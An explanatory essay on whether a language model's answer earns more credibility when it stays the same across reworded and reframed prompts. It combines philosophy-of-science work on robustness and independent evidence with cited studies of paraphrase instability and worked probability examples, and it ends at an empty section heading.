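# Does a language model's answer become more credible when it survives changes of wording and framing?

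## Why a stable answer looks like a true one

People use large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text, to look up facts, check claims and get advice. The models sometimes give false answers as fluently as true ones, so a user who does not already know the answer needs some other way to tell good replies from bad. One simple way is to ask again in different words, then trust the answer less if it changes and more if it stays the same. The distrust is easy to defend, since two conflicting answers cannot both be right. The added trust is harder to justify, and philosophers of science were arguing about versions of this problem long before language models existed.

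Suppose someone wants to know whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and puts the question to a model in five ways:

- Which city is farther north, Rome or New York?
- Does Rome or New York have the higher latitude?
- Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?
- New York is farther north than Rome, isn't it?
- Quelle ville se trouve le plus au nord, Rome ou New York ?

The model answers all five times that Rome is farther north than New York, even when the question is worded to suggest New York. This is correct, since Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7. Many people would guess New York because its winters are much colder. A user without a map sees only five matching answers and will probably find them reassuring. But a model that wrongly answered New York all five times would be just as consistent.

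A framing is any way of putting a question to a model, including its wording, its format, the order of the options, any role the user assigns to the model and the surrounding text. Framings are equivalent if they ask the same question and convey the same relevant information, so they share a correct answer. The five above are equivalent, though the leading question is a slightly less certain case because it also reveals what the asker believes. That belief is hardly evidence about latitude, so the right answer is still Rome. An answer is stable if the model gave it under every framing someone tried.

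*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher version of the leading question. The test re-asks a model a question in five new wordings, each beginning with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". A model that changes its answer may be reacting to the new wording or to the pressure, and only comparing the three openings gives some idea which.

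### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt consists of the user's text and any instructions the developer has added. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to a neural network. The network uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The developer set these weights beforehand by training the network on a huge amount of text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, using the same procedure. Unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or another tool, it does not look up Rome's latitude in a table. What it learned about Rome in training affects the reply through the probabilities.

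Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, while under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts those probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model is about to name a city and gives Rome a probability of 0.6 and New York 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it will answer New York about four times in ten, and at 0.5 about three times in ten. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers Rome every time, even though its original probabilities were close to even. A user who gets ten identical replies to one prompt at temperature zero therefore learns almost nothing from the last nine.

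Rewording a question makes the network calculate new probabilities, while sampling again only takes another draw from the same ones. Rome might have a probability of 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.3 under another, and in the second case even greedy decoding will produce New York.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared how much answers vary across wordings with how much they vary across repeated samples of the same wording. They gave four models about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and took five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small open model Qwen-3 8B gave answers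 that differed in correctness in 17.2 percent of pairs across wordings and 6.6 percent of pairs across samples. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which it got about 1 percent right. The correctness of a model's answers can't vary much when they are nearly always wrong, and a switch from one wrong answer to another does not count as a difference.

Greedy decoding did not remove the variation either. Repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, because the systems that run the models do not repeat their calculations exactly. Changing the wording changed correctness in up to 16.4 percent of cases.

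### Three claims that a stable answer might support

Someone holding five matching answers could draw any of three conclusions, and they are easy to run together.

The most modest is that the answer is not an accident of the wording. The five framings are direct evidence for this, because each rules out a possible cause. Reversing the options tests whether the model just picked the city that came first. The leading question tests whether it goes along with the asker, and the French version tests whether some English phrase was responsible. Other possible causes remain. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which deals with comparison questions like this one, notes that a minor rewording can flip which of two things a model picks, and examines whether accuracy changes when the question asks for the smaller thing instead of the larger. For the two cities, this would mean asking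 which lies farther south. A model that just favours the word "Rome" would answer all five framings correctly but get this question wrong.

A stronger conclusion is that Rome is the model's settled answer, meaning the answer it would give under every equivalent framing, tested or not. Five framings are a small sample to support that conclusion. If the user picks framings at random, a model that would switch to New York on one equivalent framing in ten still has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of answering Rome on all five. Over 32 framings the chance drops to about 3 percent. But nobody picks framings at random, and thirty mild variations on one sentence may test less than five framings that differ a lot. Faghih and colleagues label a question "reliable" when a model answers it correctly in every wording they tried, and they add that the label does not extend to all the wordings they could have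 tried.

The user usually wants to conclude that the answer is true. Testing every equivalent framing, if that were possible, would establish which answer the model settles on, but not whether that answer is correct. If a model always gives the same position for Rome, for example, the user still needs a reason to believe that Rome is there. That reason has to come from a further premise, roughly that models settle on true answers to questions like this one far more often than on false ones. The rest of this report examines how far one can get from "the wording did not cause this" to "this is true", and what other premises are needed.

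### Why guesses ought to scatter

ேasking a question again in different words is a sound everyday way to check whether someone knows the answer. A woman who knows her brother's birthday gives the same date however she is asked, while a stranger who has to make one up each time will give different dates. If the stranger picks days of the year at random, the chance of naming the same day five times in a row is about one in 18 billion. Agreement is much weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between Rome and New York will give five matching answers one time in sixteen.

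Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, tested this idea with birth dates. They took 128 people from Wikipedia's lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, and asked several models for each person's date of birth in 32 wordings. The wordings combined five small changes, such as "day" for "date". The temperature was at or near zero, so random sampling contributed little to the variation. GPT-4, as of July 2023, gave the correct date in 54.4 percent of its replies. When all 32 replies for a person matched, the date was correct 90.8 percent of the time. Across the models, replies also agreed more for people whose Wikipedia pages drew more readers, with a correlation of 0.72. This fits well with the everyday reasoning that a model gives a date more consistently if the date appeared often in its training text.

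These are old models, and the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Also, if most of the people with 32 matching dates were famous, agreement partly just sorted easy questions from hard ones. A user who already knows that the person is famous, and so expects the model to be right, may learn less from agreement than the jump from 54 to 91 percent suggests.

The same experiment contains a case that ought to worry anyone who relies on the test. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave 32 matching dates for 20 of the people and was right about one of them. The everyday reasoning assumes a guesser who starts afresh at each question. A model at temperature zero does nothing of the kind. It goes back to the same weights and returns its most probable guess, and if small changes of wording leave that guess on top, the model will repeat it every time. (Jacomy and Borra's index of agreement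 is an early example of a consistency score, a number for how far a model's answers agree.)

### Wittgenstein's newspapers

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated the opposite intuition in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. In the German text, which the Wittgenstein Project publishes online, a speaker is unsure when a train leaves and checks by recalling the timetable page. Wittgenstein replies that this confirms nothing unless the remembered page can itself be tested for correctness, because justification means appealing to something independent. Otherwise the speaker is like a person who buys "several copies of today's morning paper" to make sure that what it says is true.

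Wittgenstein made the remark while discussing whether a language that only one person could understand is possible, not as a lesson about evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, readers have often mistaken section 265 for a worry about unreliable memory, when the issue is whether there was ever anything definite to remember. His image of the newspapers still applies to evidence, but it needs some care.

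Much of this also applies to language models. All five framings of the question about Rome go to the same weights, which came from the same training. Suppose the training text associated New York with snow, and snow with the north, so strongly that the model got the comparison wrong. The error could then appear under every framing, just as a false story appears in every copy of a newspaper. Sending an identical prompt again at temperature zero adds almost no evidence that the answer is true, because the model will nearly always repeat it.

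The comparison with a second copy of a newspaper is weaker when the question is reworded. The second copy matches the first whether the story is true or false, so the match isn't evidence either way. Answers to reworded questions often differ, so a model that keeps its answer has passed a test it could have failed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sets of paraphrases checked to have the same meaning, using greedy decoding throughout. In the worst case, 47 percent of the sets contained conflicting results, such as a correct answer to one paraphrase and an incorrect answer to another. GPT-4.1, one of the most accurate models in the study, still had conflicts in about 30 percent of the sets from SimpleQA and 15 percent of those from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

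Rewording a question to a language model is more like phoning the reporter who wrote a story, and asking five questions about it from different angles, than like consulting the stack of newspapers. A reporter who invented the story may well give inconsistent answers, but one who faithfully wrote down what a lying source said will answer consistently.

Buying different newspapers may not help either, because they sometimes print the same story. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a program that detects near-copies over 200,000 English news articles and matched 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. Many of these were agency stories or pieces shared between papers with the same owner. They then tested whether language models discount such repetition. The models read reports about invented people, so they could not rely on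 prior knowledge, and judged whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the false claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. For phi4, a larger model, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with plain copies. Three reprints did not significantly raise its acceptance of false claims, and it accepted none when a note stated that all three came from one wire story. But it accepted every false claim after three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36 percent when a note stated that these were rewrites of a single story. Nothing in the reports showed that anyone had gathered the information separately. The experiment tested models, so it does not measure how easily people mistake rewording for independent confirmation, but a user who rewords a question five times and counts five confirmations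 risks the same mistake.

Robustness analysis varies the assumptions or methods behind a result to see whether the result remains. People who study it have long worried about whether varied sources are also independent. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who hoped to find truth at "the intersection of independent lies", and the philosopher William Wimsatt, who warned of an "illusory robustness" that arises when people assume independence without establishing it.

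## What robustness can confirm, according to philosophers of science

Levins's phrase about independent lies grew out of a practical difficulty in population biology. No model can include everything that happens in a real population, so biologists have to simplify, and most simplifications are strictly false. With only one model, they can't tell whether a result comes from something the model gets right or from one of the falsehoods. In 1966 Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

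Philosophers usually illustrate this with predators and prey. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra described two such species with a pair of equations, in which V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change. Prey multiply at the rate r and predators die at the rate m, while a measures how easily predators catch prey and b how efficiently they turn a catch into offspring. Both numbers stay constant when there are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. With r = 0.5, m = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, that makes 300 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1 lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.4, which moves the balance to 400 prey and 40 predators. Biologists call this increase in prey, despite the poison killing some of them, the Volterra principle.

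The equations falsely assume that a predator can eat without limit. But as Houkes and colleagues describe, Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman also derived the principle from models that track individual animals instead of population totals. All these models assume that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators. On Levins's reasoning, this shared assumption, rather than the false ones, produces the result.

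Wimsatt extended the idea in 1981 from models to science in general. In his sense, something is robust if it stays the same across several ways of arriving at it that are at least partly independent, such as calculations, observations or measurements. He wanted to use robustness to separate what is trustworthy from what is unreliable or fleeting. The warning about illusory robustness applies to the independence condition, because scientists can count how many results agree but have to judge whether the ways of reaching them are independent.

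### Measurements and derivations

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, objected to treating robustness as a good thing wherever it appears. The word covers several different things, and a reason for valuing one may not apply to another. One of these is measurement robustness, which is agreement between different procedures for measuring something in the world. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, as one example. The physicist Jean Perrin found that thirteen distinct kinds of measurement agreed on this number. This is triangulation, or checking a claim by several methods that could go wrong in different ways.

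Derivational robustness is agreement between calculations or proofs that start from different assumptions. Researchers can show that the Volterra principle has this robustness without collecting data on animal populations.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, uses bathroom scales to explain why the difference matters. Harris imagines standing on several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, all showing 300 pounds. If the true weight is something else, unrelated faults in all the scales happen to have produced the same wrong figure. If the weight really is 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the same body pressed on every scale. Predator–prey models have no such contact with animals. Even if the Volterra principle is true of the fish in the Adriatic, the fish didn't cause the models to agree, so the truth of the principle doesn't by itself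 explain the agreement. One would also need a reason to think that the models suit the system they describe.

Agreement between measurements can mislead too. The argument from the scales assumes that they share no systematic error. Harris quotes a related warning from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that instruments will also agree if they accurately measure the wrong thing. For example, ten excellent scales will give the same figure for someone wearing a heavy coat, but that figure will include the weight of the coat.

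### Brownian motion and the elimination of rivals

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moved in water. He first ruled out currents and evaporation as causes. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so their form might have been responsible, but pollen of other shapes moved as well. The cause might also have been some force in living matter, but when Brown ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, the dust moved too.

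Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, and Brownian motion persisted, though it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the agitation of the liquid's molecules. Looking back over the experiments, Perrin concluded that movements within the liquid had to be the cause.

What did all these experiments contribute, beyond adding to the pile? Schupbach answers that each one eliminated a rival explanation that the earlier ones had left standing. On this account a new test adds support under five conditions:

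1. Scientists have already found the result by other means.
2. The hypothesis they favour would explain those findings, but so would a rival.
3. The two compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
4. If the favoured hypothesis is right, the new test should give the same result again, and if the rival is right, it should not.
5. The new test does give the same result.

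In the mineral dust example, the favoured hypothesis is that molecular motion moves the particles, and the rival is that a vital force in living things does. Both would explain why pollen moves, but a vital force gives no reason to expect powdered stone to move.

Schupbach makes the fourth condition precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence:

explanatory power = (p − q) / (p + q)

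Here p is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence is found, and q is its probability if the evidence is not found. The measure runs from −1 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that molecular motion and the vital force are the only explanations left and that each has a probability of 0.5. If both hypotheses give a 95 percent chance that another kind of pollen will move, their probabilities stay at 0.5 whether it moves or not, and the measure is zero. Now suppose that molecular motion gives a 95 percent chance that stone dust will move, and the vital force gives 5 percent. Movement then raises the probability of molecular motion to 0.95, while stillness would have lowered it to 0.05, so the measure is 0.9. The fourth condition requires a value close to 1, given the earlier results.

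On this account, tests need not look very different from one another. Brown's experiments with pollen and with stone used the same liquid and much the same procedure, so a hidden fault in one would probably have affected the other, and they are not independent by the usual probabilistic definitions. The result with stone dust was still evidence against a vital force. A colleague who repeated the pollen experiment in another country, with a better microscope and a different lamp, would have changed far more but provided no evidence against a vital force.

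### The mesosome

Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane inside the cell, which biologists called the mesosome. Experiments eventually showed that mesosomes appeared with some methods of preserving and preparing cells for the microscope but not others, and researchers concluded that the preparation had created them. Schupbach takes the case from the philosopher Sylvia Culp.

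As long as laboratories prepared their bacteria in similar ways, more pictures could not have exposed the mistake, because mesosomes would appear in every new picture whether they were real or made by the preparation. Using different species of bacteria and different observers would have added to the agreement without ruling out the second possibility. The biologists needed to vary the preparation, and the agreement ended once someone did. Whether the case counts as a failure or a success for robustness therefore depends on whether one includes only the early pictures, which agreed on something that was not there, or also the later experiments.

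### The dispute over models

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized Levins's proposal in 1993. They pointed out that deriving a result a second time provides no new data about nature, so any direct evidence for the result is no stronger than before. The models must also share an assumption, so their agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks".

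Houkes and colleagues illustrate the objection with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which places two groups on a checkerboard and lets people move. The groups end up in separate neighbourhoods even if people only want a third of their neighbours to belong to their own group. Suppose a result holds in every version of the model, however far the residents can see across the board. We may conclude that it holds in a real city only if we have reason to believe one of these versions describes the city correctly, and the agreement between the versions is not such a reason.

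Weisberg's defence gives up part of what Levins had claimed. According to Harris, Weisberg holds that robustness analysis discovers a conditional theorem, such as "other things being equal, if predators and prey affect each other in this way, a general poison favours the prey", but does not confirm it. The confirmation comes from whatever evidence justified biologists in using such equations for populations. Weisberg calls this low-level confirmation. Harris considers the notion unclear, and it leaves open how strongly that evidence supports the theorem.

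In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) argue that robustness can increase confidence in a model's result. In some economic models, for example, firms cluster together when transport is cheap, provided that there are economies of scale and firms have market power. Some versions assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, while others assume that part of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but if there is no prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same way, the result deserves more confidence when it follows from both than when it follows from only one. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that this works only if the assumptions the models share are reasonably realistic, and that robustness alone does not guarantee truth.

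Harris, responding to an earlier version of this argument from 2010, finds it ambiguous. The claim that a result depends on the shared assumptions may be about the models ("model land") or about the actual world. Comparing models could at best support the claim about model land, and extending it to the world needs a separate argument. Harris also objects that the argument relies on an implausible kind of independence, since anyone who learns that one model yields a result will expect a second model with the same core to yield it too. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen (2024) accepts this criticism of the joint paper but maintains that robustness can raise confidence a little without such independence.

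In 2025, Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more radical objection, which Lehtinen reports and answers in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. They argue that when a set of assumptions implies a result, that implication is a logical truth. Under the usual rules of probability, an ideally rational reasoner assigns every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so deriving one cannot change the probability of anything else. Such a reasoner therefore learns nothing by deriving the Volterra principle from ten more models.

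Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know everything their assumptions imply, and learn something when they find out. Lehtinen proposes that modellers should become more confident that a result depends on assumption X when they derive it from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, and less confident when they derive it without X. Lotka and Volterra, for example, had assumed that prey cannot take cover. When later modellers let the prey hide and still derived the principle, they could rule out that assumption as a source and be more confident that the principle depends on the others.

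This improves our understanding of the models, but Lehtinen grants that it is not yet evidence about nature. It can support claims about nature indirectly. If a climate model's forecast depends on the same components as its account of past temperatures, and temperature readings have confirmed that account, then the forecast gains some support too. Showing that both results are robust makes it more credible that they depend on the same components. Lehtinen expects the gain to be modest, and writes that this sort of confirmation "may never be very strong".

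Schupbach hoped a single account would cover both models and experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for Brownian motion but rejects it for cases where the models contradict one another, as with two climate models that represent clouds in incompatible ways and both predict strong warming. Harris compares the scientist to a detective questioning people about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, so "they all saw it" cannot explain why they all name the same suspect. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once one person in Room B has answered, a second person's answer is therefore certain and rules nothing out.

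A scientist who thinks that at most one of the climate models can be right for good reasons is in the same position as the detective in Room A. One who thinks that the models' differences on clouds are irrelevant to the result is in the position of the detective in Room B. Schupbach's conditions fail in both rooms, but Harris still thinks agreement can be evidence. In Room A it is good evidence as long as nobody has colluded, because the more people name the suspect, the more likely it is that the one real witness is among them. In Room B, answers after the first add no evidence.

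Lehtinen also objects to Schupbach's fourth condition, which requires near-certainty that the result will reappear if the favoured hypothesis is right. A modeller who is nearly certain that a result will survive a change must already think the change unimportant, and so learns little when the result survives. This objection seems fair for derivations, but it applies less to Brown, because he did not know what the dust would do.

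According to Houkes and colleagues, philosophers generally agree that robustness alone cannot show that a model's result is true of the world. They still disagree about whether robustness adds anything once there is independent evidence for the assumptions the models share.

### Which rivals rewording eliminates

These philosophers were writing about experiments and scientific models, so applying their work to prompts takes an argument, which others may dispute. In the earlier example, a user with no map received the answer "Rome" under five framings. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned the correct comparison. The wording may have produced the answer, for instance because the model tends to pick the city named first. Or the model may have learned a falsehood, in which case New York is farther north.

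Reversing the order of the cities is a good way to tell whether a model has learned the truth or tends to pick the first city. A model that has learned the truth should still answer "Rome", while a model that picks the first city should switch to "New York". If the answer stays the same, all five of Schupbach's conditions hold, and the result supports the explanation that the model has learned the truth. The same test cannot separate a learned truth from a learned falsehood, because a model that has learned that Rome lies farther north will give that answer in either order, whether or not it is true. The fourth condition then fails, as it did for the vital force when Brown tried another kind of pollen.

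Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the user's confidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model answers Rome because it learned a truth, a 30 percent chance that the wording produced the answer, and a 20 percent chance that the model learned a falsehood. Suppose also that half the answers produced by wording are right by luck. The probability that Rome is correct is then 65 percent. If further framings rule out the wording, the other two explanations share its 30 percent in their original ratio of five to two. The probability that Rome is correct rises to about 71 percent, but the probability of a learned falsehood also rises, from 20 to about 29 percent. More framings would not change either figure.

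The calculation assumes that models repeat learned falsehoods as consistently as learned truths. If they repeat falsehoods less consistently in practice, a stable answer is stronger evidence of truth than these figures suggest, and only experiments can show how much stronger. Philosophers can only say that without some such difference, stability does not favour truth over falsehood or the reverse.

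Schupbach's account also implies that framings should be chosen for the rival explanations they can eliminate. Swapping two city names eliminates a more serious rival than translating the question into French, even though the translation looks like a bigger change. Thirty polite variations on one sentence may eliminate hardly any rivals that the first few had not. Lehtinen's complaint supports the same advice, since an answer gains little credibility by surviving a change that nobody suspected would matter. This needs qualifying for language models, because harmless-looking paraphrases change their answers often enough that few edits can be assumed not to matter.

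The mesosome is the closer parallel for a learned falsehood. Every framing goes through the same weights, much as every bacterium went through a similar preparation. Rewording the question doesn't vary that step, but looking Rome up in an atlas does. Asking the same model a different question may sometimes help too. Suppose a model places New York farther north than Rome because it associates New York with snow. If the user asks for each city's latitude separately, the model may give two correct numbers that contradict its own comparison. That would expose the error, but it requires a new question, not a rewording of the original. The check also fails if the model has learned a wrong latitude.

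### Is an answer a measurement or a derivation?

A model's answer can arguably be treated as a measurement. Surveyors established where Rome is, atlases and websites published its coordinates, and developers trained the model on text that contained them. Rome's actual position therefore helped to cause the answer, whereas the fish in the Adriatic had no effect on the equations. If the model's answers agree across different wordings, the truth can be part of the reason they agree.

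On this reading, however, using five framings is more like stepping on one scale five times in slightly different ways than using five scales from different manufacturers. Repeating the measurement is worthwhile because it can expose an unreliable scale, but a scale that gives the same figure every time can still be wrong by ten pounds. The warning from Bovens and Hartmann also applies, because a language model might be a rather accurate instrument for measuring what people write. What people write about the latitude of a famous city is nearly always true, but a model that accurately reflects common opinion could also repeat a popular misconception in every wording.

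One reason to call the answer a derivation is that a trained model without a search tool gets no new information about Rome when the user rephrases the question. Lehtinen observes that repeating an experiment can be informative, while deriving the same result again from the same assumptions is not. Sending the same prompt twice at temperature zero is much closer to repeating a derivation.

If the answer is a derivation, the weights correspond to the shared core of the models, and the framing corresponds to the assumptions that modellers vary. Five matching answers then support the conditional claim that, given these weights, the answer is "Rome" however one asks. This claim is about the model's settled answer, so it belongs to model land. The objection from McLoone, Orzack and Sober has little practical force here, because no user can work out in advance what billions of weights imply, and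 running the prompt is the only realistic way to find out.

Concluding that the model has named the right city requires evidence that the core is sound. The obvious evidence is a record of the model's checked answers to similar questions. If Lehtinen is right about indirect support, such a record helps only to the extent that the model produces the checked and unchecked answers in the same way. A model could be excellent at naming capitals and poor at comparing latitudes, and a user who only reworded the latitude question would not find this out.

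Each reading fits part of the process. Training resembles measurement because facts about the world affect the weights through what people wrote. When the model answers, it computes what those weights imply for a particular prompt, which resembles derivation. Rewording the prompt varies only the answering, so it can reveal faults there but not faults from training.

Once a user is satisfied that the model will answer "Rome" however the question is asked, further framings add no support for that answer. They are like further people in Harris's Room B, who will all name the same suspect whether or not they saw the murder. But at the start the user does not know that the model will keep giving the same answer, and trying a few framings is a reasonable way to find out.

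## How much probability repeated agreement adds

A user who has already heard "Rome" once might wonder how much a second "Rome" should raise their confidence. Probability theory gives an exact answer, but only after the user has said how the second answer depends on the first. The calculation is easiest with odds. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 3 to 1 to 75 percent. When new evidence arrives,

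new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the user has no idea which city lies farther north and asks a friend who gets such comparisons right 78 percent of the time. If the friend names Rome, the likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, and the probability that Rome lies farther north rises from 50 to 78 percent.

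Suppose five such friends all name Rome. If their mistakes are independent, the five ratios multiply to about 560, and the probability rises to 99.8 percent. Although each friend is wrong fairly often, all five will be wrong together on only about one question in 2,000.

The multiplication requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one friend's answer doesn't help predict another's. The answers can still be correlated, but only because each depends on whether the claim is true. After the first friend says "Rome", the chance that the second will say it too rises from 50 to about 66 percent, because Rome is now more likely to be the truth.

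Stegenga and Menon (2017) generalize this in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. If two pieces of evidence each support a claim, and are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, then together they support it more than either does alone. Stegenga and Menon add that this is a modest result given how demanding the conditions are, since a scientist would have to know a lot about how the evidence was produced to be sure that they hold.

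### Different methods that still depend on each other

People often judge whether methods are independent by looking at how they work. Two kinds of microscope that rely on unrelated physics seem independent, and so do a blood test and a questionnaire. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it does not guarantee conditional independence.

Their example is a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, California. The detective finds a blond hair and type A blood, both from the murderer. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond, against 40 percent of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would give 69 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40 percent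 of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 percent. The clues are dependent because of how hair color and blood type are distributed among the suspects, even though the laboratory made no errors and the two tests share no equipment or theory.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived. A more common problem is that the tests share a step, like the preparation that produced the mesosomes. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria, including chemical analysis, ultraviolet absorption and the effects of enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 percent undetected protein, and that the protein might be what carried the traits. The critics were right about the shared step, although biologists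 later accepted that the substance was DNA. A shared step weakens the argument from agreement but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

A shared assumption weakens agreement much only if it could well be wrong. If two instruments both depend on the theory of light waves, this barely weakens their agreement as evidence, because that theory is practically certain. A language model's answers all depend on the same weights, and whether those weights hold the truth about Rome is what the user wants to know. Suppose New York were farther north. A first "Rome" would then suggest that the model had learned a falsehood, which would make a second "Rome" more likely. The answers are connected even given that the claim is false, so the user can't simply multiply the ratios.

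### Goldman's test for a second voice

A second answer can add some support without being fully independent of the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out the minimum independence needed while asking how a layperson should weigh the opinions of specialists. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a thousand followers repeat the guru's claim, a listener has no more reason to believe it than after hearing the guru alone. This holds even if the guru, and therefore each follower, is usually right.

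The test compares two probabilities, both calculated on the assumption that the first person has already asserted the claim:

- the probability that the second person agrees if the claim is true
- the probability that the second person agrees if the claim is false

A follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the guru's claim is true by the chance that the follower would agree if it were true, divided by the chance that they would agree if it were false. For a blind follower both chances are 100 percent, so the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 for someone who repeats 80 percent of what the guru says whether or not it is true, whom Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Someone who would agree with 90 percent of the guru's true claims and 60 percent of the false ones has a factor of 1.5, so their agreement adds some support even though the guru heavily influences them.

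Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can make a belief more probable. The second person may have reached the belief separately, like another eyewitness, or may have looked for faults in the first person's reasons that would have changed their mind. Reframing a question cannot provide the first kind of support, because the same weights produce both answers. It may sometimes provide something closer to the second, if the model works through the problem again and could notice a mistake.

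David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that voices which are not independent can sometimes add something, and that Goldman's formal argument for the broader principle that they never do depends on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose this guru over several others because the guru was usually right, the follower's agreement carries some information about the guru. A listener who knows how the follower came to agree can allow for this when comparing the two probabilities.

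### A simple model of settled answers

A simple probability model with invented inputs can illustrate the case of a reworded question. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right before anyone asks. With probability c, the language model has a settled answer, which is correct with probability a. If it has no settled answer, each framing independently produces the right answer with probability q.

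A user tries n framings and gets the same answer every time. This can happen with a correct answer in two ways: either the answer is settled and correct, or it is unsettled and came out right n times in a row. The probability of one or the other is ca + (1−c)qⁿ. The corresponding probability for a wrong answer is c(1−a) + (1−c)(1−q)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that a unanimous answer is true:

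P(true) = [ca + (1−c)qⁿ] / [c + (1−c)(qⁿ + (1−q)ⁿ)]

Suppose the model has a settled answer to 70 percent of such questions (c = 0.7), 90 percent of its settled answers are correct (a = 0.9), and it answers the other questions by coin toss (q = 0.5). The table shows the results, along with what the user would calculate by treating the framings as independent. The last column repeats the calculation with only 40 percent of settled answers correct.

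| Matching framings | Settled answers 90% correct | Same, but treating framings as independent | Settled answers 40% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | over 0.9999 | 0.40 |

After five matching framings, the probability that the answer is true is 0.89, and further matching framings cannot raise it above 0.90. A user who multiplies the likelihood ratios would put the chance of error at one in 500, but it is about one in nine. The first answer contributes a ratio of 3.5, and the next four together contribute only 2.3, not the 158 that the user's multiplication assumes.

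The terms with qⁿ and (1−q)ⁿ shrink as n grows, because an unsettled answer rarely comes out the same many times in a row. That leaves ca/c, which equals a, the accuracy of settled answers. A user can therefore learn from rewording that an answer is settled, but once they know that, their confidence can only be as high as a. When a is 0.40, agreement lowers confidence slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40.

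Applying Goldman's test to each framing in turn gives the same result. In the first example, a second framing repeats a correct first answer 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 66 percent of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.4. Agreement from the sixth framing multiplies them by only 1.05. By then the user is almost sure the answer is settled, and further framings are nearly non-discriminating reflectors.

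Much of the value of rewording comes from exposing disagreement. In the first example, five framings produce conflicting answers to 28 percent of questions. The user then knows that the model is guessing at random, and should lower their confidence from 78 percent to 50. For the other 72 percent of questions, confidence rises to 89 percent. The average over all questions is still 78 percent, because rewording separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones without making the model's answers more accurate.

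#### Agreement that is too good to be true

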